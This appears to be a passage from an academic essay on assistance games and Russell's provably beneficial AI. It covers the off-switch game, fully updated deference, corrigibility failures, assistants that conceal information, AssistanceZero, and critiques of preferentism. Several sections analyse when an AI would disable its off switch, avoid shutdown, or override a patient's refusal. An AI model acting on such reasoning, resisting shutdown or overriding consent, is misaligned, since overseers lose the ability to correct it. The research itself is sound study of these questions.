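If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected utility of waiting is ½[10(1 − ε)] + ½[−6ε] = 5 − 8ε. Once ε exceeds 0.375, this falls below 2, the expected utility of acting without asking, so the robot does better to act. More generally, let G be the expected gain from good outcomes if the robot acts, here 5, and let L be the expected loss from bad ones, here 3. When acting looks better than switching off, waiting is better still only if ε is less than L/(G + L). The smaller the expected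 loss is relative to the expected gain, the less human error it takes for the robot to stop asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of error, in which people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake but often do when the options are nearly equal. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is σ²s − |μ|c. Here c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her willingness to let the robot proceed rises with U. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is more uncertain, and less so when the person's decisions have little to do with U. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler a big red off switch.

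Making the machine extremely uncertain would make it more deferential but less useful, because it could no longer identify which actions were worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. When it had more actions to choose from, giving it the same incentive to wait reduced its value more.

### Uncertainty that nothing can reduce

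Uncertainty about preferences does not make a machine cautious if it can never learn more about them. Suppose Robbie thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 and has no way to find out which. The expected payoff from p paperclips and q staples is ½(0.2p + 0.8q) + ½(0.8p + 0.2q) = 0.5p + 0.5q. He will make 50 of each, just as he would if he were certain θ was 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot that will get no more information acts as if θ were its average.

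The off switch works in the same way. If the person decides by tossing a coin, her answer has no connection with U, and waiting yields ½ × 2 = 1, less than the 2 from acting at once. A robot that sees the switch as something that might stop it for no reason, as lightning might, has no incentive to keep the switch working. The incentive comes from the prospect of learning from someone, so it is not obvious that other kinds of doubt, such as doubt about which moral theory is true, would have a similar effect.

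### What happens when the machine has finished learning?

This leads directly to the objection known as fully updated deference, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has pressed against Russell's group at Berkeley. People would argue that an uncertain AI should let them shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it does not. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the AI would do better to learn what they know by watching them. Once it has done so, it can learn nothing more from their decisions and has no reason to defer.

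The arithmetic supports the objection. As the machine learns, it stops considering actions that it expects to turn out badly, so L shrinks, and so does the rate of human error it will tolerate. It can also sometimes learn without asking. In the example with +10 and −6, a robot that could discover U for itself would get 5 without deferring, which is more than the 5 − 8ε it would get by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they write, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

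Defenders of the program can reply that this is harmless if the machine has learned the right thing. A machine that knows what a person prefers, and everything else relevant that she knows, will never do anything she would have good reason to stop. The danger is a machine that is confident and wrong, which can happen even after unlimited learning if its designers gave it a set of possible preferences that left out the true ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It is uncertain about the color and will look for evidence about it, but every possibility it considers involves paperclips.

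The central disagreement is therefore whether designers can choose a prior broad enough to include what people actually want. The program's defenders think research on learning preferences has to solve this problem in any case. The critics want an off switch that still works if that research fails. Uncertainty about θ does not give them one, because it protects people only from errors the designers allowed for, and not from a prior that leaves out people's actual preferences.

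### Wrong models of the person

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used small formal examples to show that a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers make errors in the family of reward functions it considers. Carey argued that a system's obedience should depend on less than the correctness of an entire prior, for instance on one small module that engineers have checked.

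Simply making the machine obedient also has a drawback. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they prefer can always do better for them than one that follows their orders literally. This advantage shrinks if the robot is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. They suggest that robots should use judgment about when to obey but lean toward obedience.

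A recent example shows how little has to go wrong. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot makes the standard assumption that the person acts as if she were building alone. On that assumption, she would always put her block at the side if she wanted A, and would do so half the time if she wanted B. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if she wants A, and seeing one raises the robot's probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b).

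Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A. If she puts a block at the side, the probability rises only to ⅓, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and also completes B. Whenever the starting probability b is below ⅓, she cannot get shape A whatever she does. She cannot correct the robot even though it shares her payoff, is uncertain about her goal and updates its beliefs correctly.

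Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top, because the robot would then complete B more reliably. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side, however unlikely it thought A was beforehand. They prove that a single round of this reasoning solves the game completely, but only for games in which the person can signal each goal with a different action without giving anything up.

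*Human Control* (2023) proves a more general guarantee, but it requires four conditions that a household robot would rarely meet together. The system must be able to control whether it shuts down. The person must never ask for shutdown when it is not needed. The system must know everything the person observes except for one hidden variable, and its other observations must reveal that variable with certainty.

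### Neth's objection

The most careful philosophical criticism comes from Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the utility of the booking could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob misheard her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking then yields 40.5 − 41ε, and once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking. (When several people share one machine, they may even have an incentive to mislead it, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*,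 point out.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth shows that the comparison is inexact. Rob could learn what Alice says and still ignore it, but deferring to her means doing what she says. If ε is 2 percent, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but he will book the hotel whatever she answers.

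Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, so an advanced machine would have reason to doubt that it will always update correctly. Neth concludes that "provably beneficial" AI faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a machine will defer, but real machines may not satisfy them, and little follows from weak assumptions.

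Neth's 1.2 percent limit depends on Alice being as likely to err about a terrible hotel as about one she hardly cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume an error pattern in which mistakes cluster where little is at stake. With their noise parameter set to 1, Alice would answer wrongly about 1.4 percent of the time, which is above the limit. Asking would still yield about 40.48, more than the 40 from booking at once, because nearly all her mistakes would lose her little. This weakens the numerical example but not the general argument, since people also lie to others and to themselves about things that matter greatly to them.

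Another reply is that if Alice's answers are unreliable, Rob is right not to ask her. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the program began because a correct objective is hard to write down, and a correct prior over objectives may be just as hard. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill. Russell gives the example of a plan that would halt climate change but turn the sky orange, and a machine with enough confidence in such a plan would carry it out without asking.

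Perhaps deferring in every case is the wrong goal, as the example of the toddler in the car suggests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that a system not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and allows that the right behavior may differ elsewhere. It also drops an earlier requirement that the system never cause such a request, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. Someone would still have to specify the circumstances, but that is a smaller task than specifying everything people care about.

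### When the machine knows more than the person

In the off-switch game, the person knows exactly how good the proposed action is. An advanced machine would often know things about its plans that she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this difference in knowledge and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. This happens because she decides on the evidence she has, and a machine with more evidence can tell that some of her decisions will turn out badly. Letting the two communicate through a limited channel can make the machine defer less than it would with no communication.

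In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether a machine that fully shares a person's goals would ever hide information from her. In their first example, the best assistant reveals its own failures. The assistant installs a program for a user, who must then decide whether to run an experiment with it. The installation works half the time. The experiment gains her 1 if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it failed, so without a report her expected result is −0.5 and she should not run it. If the assistant turns on error reporting first, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and her expected gain is 0.5.

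In other cases the best assistant conceals things, and they identify three reasons:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A user sees a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it cannot send her a message, it should hide the ones that won't.
- **To find out what she prefers.** An assistant might misdescribe two similar computers as very different ones, so that her choice between them reveals a preference it will need to know later.
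- **To make her decision easier.** A user is choosing between two settings, one of which is worthless while the other is worth either 1 or 7. A short note tells her which is better, and a long manual also tells her by how much. If she errs more often when the options look close, the note leads to an expected utility of about 3.93 and the manual to about 3.86.

The first two reasons disappear if the user and the assistant can communicate freely and understand each other, but the third can remain even when neither has private information. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Real users seldom know the policy, so they can't tell whether an assistant is hiding a list for their benefit or for another reason.

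### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the machine had about ten possible goals to consider. A machine that plans under uncertainty must account for everything it might learn later, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. The method also dropped the assumption that the person is rational, but the games it could solve were still small.

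*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell, went much further. In its game, set in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house out of blocks and an assistant helps without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person is following. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each incorrect placement or removal.

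The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it stopped guessing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how well the game is going. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one.

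Training the assistant also required a simulated person. Models of a perfectly rational builder predicted real people's moves badly and built much too fast, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning and used recordings of five people over 18 games. Working with this simulated person, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 percent and saved four actions.

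Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others like them.

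This is good evidence that assistance games can be scaled up beyond tiny examples, and that an assistant trained in one can learn from corrections. It is weaker evidence about safety. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the setup made its prior about right, and critics worry most about a wrong prior. Nobody tested whether the assistant would let a player switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments, because they found RLHF hard to apply to this game.

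### Are leading AI systems built this way?

Research on assistance games suggests that leading AI systems in 2026 are not built by solving them. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant method as training on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with RLHF. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac still treated RLHF as the conventional approach and assistance games as generally too computationally demanding to solve fully.

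Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can count as one way of playing an assistance game, in which the person's only move is to say which of two results she prefers. But it is a poor way of playing, because a system rewarded for earning approval can gain by hiding its errors. Training also typically scores one reply at a time, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train a chatbot through an assistance game instead. Each message would be a move, and θ would be a written task description hidden from the chatbot. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would then have an incentive to ask questions and none to fool the user, since it would be judged against the real task. Training would still depend on how the judge interpreted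 that task, and the developers would have to get this right in advance.

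## Can one person's values be captured as preferences?

In an assistance game, a single parameter θ stands for everything the person wants. The machine does not know θ, but the designers assume there is a θ to find. Critics call this assumption preferentism, because it treats preferences as the basic material of rationality, value and alignment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, divide it into four theses:

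1. People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyze AI systems by that standard.
3. To align an AI system with one person, designers should make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. To align it with many people, they should make it satisfy those people's preferences added together.

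Russell's first principle commits him to the third thesis. He rejects much of the first thesis because he thinks people are far from rational, but he still thinks orderly preferences lie behind their behavior. The fourth thesis matters only when a machine serves several people, while the other three can fail even for a machine with one user.

### Noisy choices

Researchers who infer preferences from behavior know that people make mistakes, and usually treat the mistakes as random. Their standard formula, called Boltzmann rationality after a similar formula in physics, is:

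P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose Harriet can either save or spend this month's spare money, and saving it is worth 1 to her while spending it is worth 0. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she saves with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent, and if β is 5, she saves more than 99 percent of the time.

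A machine can also use the formula in reverse, to infer Harriet's preferences from what she does. Suppose she prefers to save but keeps putting it off, and spends the money six months in a row. With β at 1, the probability of this is about 0.0004 if saving is worth 1 more to her than spending, and about 0.15 if spending is worth 1 more. The second figure is about 400 times the first, so a machine that started with both possibilities equally likely would conclude that she almost certainly prefers to spend. This inference goes wrong because the formula treats each month's lapse as independent of the others, when the same tendency to procrastinate causes all six.

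The formula also cannot be used to distinguish how much people care from how careful they are, because the choice depends only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. Someone with β = 2 whose utility is 1 higher for saving than for spending behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 whose utility is 2 higher for saving.

### Preference or mistake?

An obvious improvement is to have the machine learn Harriet's weaknesses along with her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions with all the person's skills and biases. Together they produce a policy π, a full account of what the person would do in every situation:

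p(R) = π

Even if a machine knows a person's policy π (how they would act in every situation) perfectly, it still has to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions. For any R, there is some planner that yields the same π.

Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, is a good test case. Some of his moves guaranteed that he would lose. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that a machine should infer that Sedol wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives four other explanations that fit every move equally well:

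- Sedol wants nothing and just makes these moves.
- He wants to make exactly these moves, and does so perfectly.
- He wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants to lose, and is as bad at losing as people had thought he was good at winning.

The last explanation reverses both the planner and the reward in the sensible one. If −p is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

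When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so "wants to lose" is about as simple as "wants to win". The first three explanations are among the simplest possible, since they add almost nothing to a description of what Sedol does. A sensible explanation probably needs much more code, because it has to specify his biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs show that the strange explanations are simple in any reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible one is more complex is a plausible conjecture.

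*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up for general readers, compares this with two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. No data could favor either theory, but the choice between them would not matter. With preferences it matters a great deal, because a machine meant to help Sedol would have to know whether to help him win or lose.

People usually agree about what someone like Sedol wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, and that machines will need some too.

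Russell treats human error as a research problem for psychology and neuroscience as well as AI. He expects people to make mistakes because nobody could plan a whole life, which by his estimate involves about twenty trillion choices, so people pursue small goals inside larger ones. Someone typing a sentence does not consider burning down the house for the insurance money, and a machine has to identify the person's current goal to interpret the next keystroke. The machine also has to account for emotion. If an angry mother slaps her ten-year-old, the machine should usually infer frustration and poor self-control, not a wish to hurt the child. Russell notes that people can interpret one another partly by imagining themselves in the same position, which a machine cannot do.

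This research could solve the problem with Harriet's savings, because a machine with a good theory of procrastination would not mistake her habit for a preference. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still apply, since a theory of error is the sort of assumption they say someone must supply. Asking Harriet what she wants also requires an assumption, because her answer is more behavior, and the machine has to assume that she usually means what she says. Brain research could show how she reaches a decision, but researchers would still have to judge which parts of the process express her goals and which interfere with them. Behavior, which Russell's third principle makes the ultimate source of information about preferences, is therefore not enough by itself.

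Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, known as resource rationality, a habit can be a reasonable way to avoid the effort of planning, and a decision reached after long thought is better evidence of what a person values than a hasty one. It also makes it very unlikely that Sedol is expertly doing the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version that counts biases as rational if they worked well in our ancestors' environment, but objected that it would be extremely hard to apply and would confuse what people want with what evolution selected for. The second objection does not apply to a version that asks only whether a habit saves the person effort now.

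### Two careers

Harriet has a preference about saving, though it may be hard to infer. In other cases, a person may have no preference for a machine to infer.

Suppose Alice has offers to teach music in her home town and to play the cello in an orchestra abroad. She thinks about it for weeks and does not find either job better. Then the school adds $500 to the salary. She prefers the improved teaching job to the original one, but she still does not prefer it to the orchestra. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra $500 would have decided the matter:

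u(teaching + $500) > u(teaching) = u(orchestra)

A person may neither prefer one of two options nor like them equally, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "preferential gap". Their example is a choice between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way. Such gaps may arise when two goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both, as may be true of a musical career and a settled life. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's ordering axiom rules out preferential gaps, so no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who has them.

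Russell would say that Alice does not yet know what she prefers. He had never tasted durian, which some people love and others compare to sewage, and he could not work out by thinking whether he would like it. Other choices are too complex to work out, as when he cannot tell which of two Go positions he would rather have. But he believes there is an answer in each case, "based on who you are now", and for careers the two films of a life would reveal it. On this view, the $500 made no difference because a small raise does not help Alice tell which job she prefers.

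Alice's reaction to the raise therefore fits both accounts, which differ over whether a gap would remain once she knew everything about both lives. Russell is clearly right about durian, because eating some would settle the question. The choice between two careers is harder, because if Alice doesn't know how to weigh music against a settled life, seeing more of both lives might not tell her.

The disagreement affects what a machine should do. In an assistance game, each possible θ is a complete set of preferences. A robot that cannot learn any more acts on the average over the possible θs, and one career will almost certainly come out slightly ahead. The robot would then have a reason to steer Alice toward it. A machine that recognized that her preferences don't rank the two careers could describe both accurately and leave the choice to her.

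Defenders of expected utility argue that Alice's attitude is irrational because someone could exploit it with what decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose she holds the improved teaching offer. She has no preference between the orchestra and either teaching offer, so she is willing to swap the improved offer for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the original teaching offer. After both swaps, she has lost $500 and gained nothing.

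Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley and others, answer that Alice can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and keep the orchestra job. This rule makes her choice depend on her past as well as her present options. Johan Gustafsson, who has given the most extensive version of the money-pump argument, accepts a principle that forbids such dependence. Whether reason requires people to maximize expected utility therefore depends partly on whether rational people may consider what they have given up.

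Gaps in preferences could even be useful in a machine. Thornley's idea is that a machine with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time would have no reason to resist being switched off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this idea to an assistant that moves between tasks. If the assistant compared rewards across tasks, it might push its user toward requests that are easy to satisfy. It would lack that incentive if it had preferences only within each task. In 2024 they did not yet know how to build such preferences into large systems.

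### The smaller apple

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) attacked economists' picture of human nature, especially Edgeworth's principle that "every agent is actuated only by self interest". Sen argued that people often act for reasons unconnected with their own welfare, and thought a choice could be "a compromise among a variety of considerations" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it does not make you worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The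 first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The second boy would be right if the first would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, but the first boy's anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness while wanting the large one.

In the *Introduction* to a book on Sen's idea of commitment, Peacock thinks the story leaves much unclear and discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's challenge to Sen's account of people who follow norms. Hausman holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant, including duty and good manners. On this definition, commitments help shape a preference, so they cannot compete with it. If the first boy would take the small apple after weighing everything, he prefers to take it.

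Russell's definition is very close to Hausman's, since he says preferences cover everything a person cares about. Sen's objection therefore defeats theories of self-interest but not Russell's. But if preferences include commitments, satisfying them does not always make the person better off, which is a problem for a program described as beneficial. A machine that helps a doctor volunteer in an epidemic is doing what she prefers, but volunteering may shorten her life.

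Russell's emphasis on whole lives also helps with the apple example. A robot that has seen the first boy take the smaller apple many times might bring him a small one. He would be annoyed, because he valued being polite, and the robot's choice of apple for him has nothing to do with that. A ranking of apples cannot express this, but a ranking of complete futures can put one in which he politely takes the small apple above one in which somebody hands it to him.

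The assistance games that researchers actually solve are less expressive, because their payoff is a sum of rewards for separate moments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a sum cannot easily represent the desire to keep a promise. Paying a friend $20 today may matter only because you promised to last week, so the description of today would have to include that promise. Utility functions over whole histories do not have this limitation, but they are much harder to learn. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, or her utility may be 1 for that exact series of purchases and 0 for any other. Both explanations fit, but the second is useless for predicting what she will want tomorrow. Russell can answer Sen by allowing preferences to range over everything, but doing so makes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem worse.

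Rankings also leave out reasons. A woman who turns down a well-paid job at a tobacco company might object to tobacco or dislike the commute. If she objects to tobacco, she will probably turn down a similar job at another tobacco company nearer home, but if she dislikes the commute, she may accept it. In either case, she ranks declining the first job above taking it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model her decision in three stages, which they call "evaluate, commensurate, decide". She evaluates each job by several standards, such as honesty or health, weighs the standards against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A machine that learned the first two stages could predict her response to jobs she has never considered, and could identify cases where she had no way to weigh one standard against another. Russell could reply that her reasons will show up in her preferences among enough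 possible futures. That is true in principle, but a machine that sees only a few of her choices would learn faster if it were told what reasons to look for.

### The frightened patient

The third thesis says that a machine should satisfy a person's preferences, which is different from doing what the person chooses. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) bases an objection on this difference, using the example of a patient who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would be better for her overall. Wright argues that an economic account of rationality can treat her refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. Followers of Immanuel Kant would instead call her irrational, because she knows what she ought to do but gives in to her fear. Wright worries that a machine built on Russell's principles would conclude that she "really" wants the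 treatment, and would force or manipulate her into having it.

Kant held that people can act out of respect for the moral law as well as to get what they want, and that this capacity is the basis of their rights. A machine designed on Kantian lines would respect the patient's refusal first, and only then help her to overcome her fear. Wright thinks a preference-satisfying machine would wrongly reverse this order. It would help with her fear in order to get the treatment done, and would value her choice only as a means to her good. Over time, powerful machines that treated people this way might make them "happy animals".

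Wright is wrong that Russell's theory has no room for weakness of will. Russell discusses someone who wishes that cake tempted them less. He thinks this person already prefers a future with less cake and wants a mind that acts on that preference more reliably. Similarly, the patient prefers the future in which she has had the treatment, but fear stops her from acting on that preference.

But this reply makes Wright's main worry more serious, because it allows a machine to classify a refusal as a malfunction. Suppose the machine assigns a 90 percent probability to the treatment being worth 10 to the patient, and a 10 percent probability to its being worth −10. Treating her without asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the machine asks, she will always refuse a treatment that is bad for her, but fear will make her refuse a good one with probability ε. Asking therefore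 has an expected utility of 9(1 − ε), which is less than 8 when ε is greater than 1/9, so the machine then does better not to ask.

Russell can reply that the patient also cares about how people treat her, and that a complete account of her preferences would include this. If she would hate forced treatment enough to reduce its value by 2, the expected utility of acting without consent falls to 6, and the machine will now ask unless ε is more than one in three. Force becomes less likely, but the machine still weighs consent against other things and will override a patient who is frightened enough. Wright holds that a competent adult's refusal settles the question. Someone could build that rule into a machine, but it would limit what the machine may do to satisfy preferences, and Russell's first principle contains no such limit.

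### Options beyond our concepts

All these cases involve options that the person can understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent machine would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that fit human concepts badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines people whose job is to serve the interests of ants.

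In one of Conitzer's stories, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies ant behavior to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer compares the Council's work to that of machines that learn uncertain human preferences from behavior. He doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The Council might give up and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

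This is a serious problem for the two films, which assume the viewer can understand what they show. Russell's fallback is that adults can at least recognize a catastrophe that someone describes to them. In another of Conitzer's stories, people enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed the animals on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies. The ants would be horrified, but they have no concept of a farm, so nobody could describe the catastrophe to them.

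The analogy depends on a very large gap in intelligence. Conitzer allows that AI may not get so far ahead, or that people might come to understand its options with enough help. He also thinks existing methods may work for the less extreme systems that many researchers have in mind. The objection doesn't apply to Russell's definition for those systems. But Russell wants his guarantees to hold however intelligent machines become, and Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that people have preferences about the options that far more intelligent machines would have.

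### Richer models of value

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how researchers use the word "values". They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and read 94 closely. Most of the 94 did not define values and used preferences as a substitute. This is good evidence that researchers use the term carelessly, but the sample probably exaggerates how much they rely on preferences, because the four starting papers are all closely tied to training AI on human feedback, which uses preference data.

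Even those data are often not preferences in Russell's sense. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, not which answer would make their own lives go better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore describe such training as teaching a system standards for its job, and they propose aligning general assistants with agreed standards for that role. They still think a single reward score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

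*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which record what a value means to a person, how it supports other values and why the person holds it. A preference ranking contains none of this. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Similarly, someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be enjoying the company of friends or may be unable to stop, and a ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

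Edelman and colleagues also criticize the written principles that some AI companies give their models, because a plain text need not specify how its values are related or how to apply them in a new case. An assistant using a thick model to help someone with their health might learn that the person wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

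Economists have tried to solve the scrolling problem using only preferences, by leaving out choices people make when addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone then has to decide what counts as addiction or good information, and that a preference ranking cannot settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports them by showing that any method of learning what people want needs assumptions that behavior does not provide.

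Thick models would make some of those assumptions explicit. They would count as values only the kinds of thing most people would recognize as values, like love or responsibility, not passing fads or addictions. Edelman and colleagues compare this to grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. But grammar rarely stops people from saying what they want, whereas a model of value could exclude something a person sincerely cares about because most people consider it a fad. Russell chose the word "preferences" partly to keep designers from making such judgments about other people's lives. Without any such judgments, though, a machine cannot tell whether the person who keeps scrolling wants to continue or wants help to stop.

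## Does the experiencing self or the remembering self decide what a person prefers?

People can be bored for most of a vacation and remember it fondly. A machine that plans their next trip needs a rule for whether to go by the boredom or the memory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this as a conflict between two selves. The experiencing self is the person as they feel each moment. Edgeworth's imaginary hedonimeter would have recorded these feelings. The remembering self is the person as they later judge the episode, and it makes the decisions, because people choose new experiences by remembering old ones.

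*Human Compatible* treats the two selves as a challenge to preference autonomy, John Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. The principle assumes that each person has one set of preferences, and an assistance game makes the same assumption by representing those preferences with a single θ. If Kahneman is right, a machine that learns from people's choices will learn what the remembering self wants, and may leave the experiencing self worse off.

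### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose extra pain if the episode ended better. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while it warmed to 15°C. Most found these last 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one. The experimenter then asked which trial they wanted to repeat.

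The long trial included all the discomfort of the short one and half a minute more, so nobody trying to minimize pain would choose it. Yet 22 of the 32 students, or 69 percent, chose the long trial. Russell calls this "the great majority", which slightly overstates the result. In a replication, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

The better ending seems to explain the choice. In the first experiment, students continuously reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points in the final half minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, only 5 chose it.

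Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. Most students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst, and they were wrong about both. Six thought it had been shorter. Nobody mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any student would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. This is plausible, though they did not test it.

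### Adding up moments

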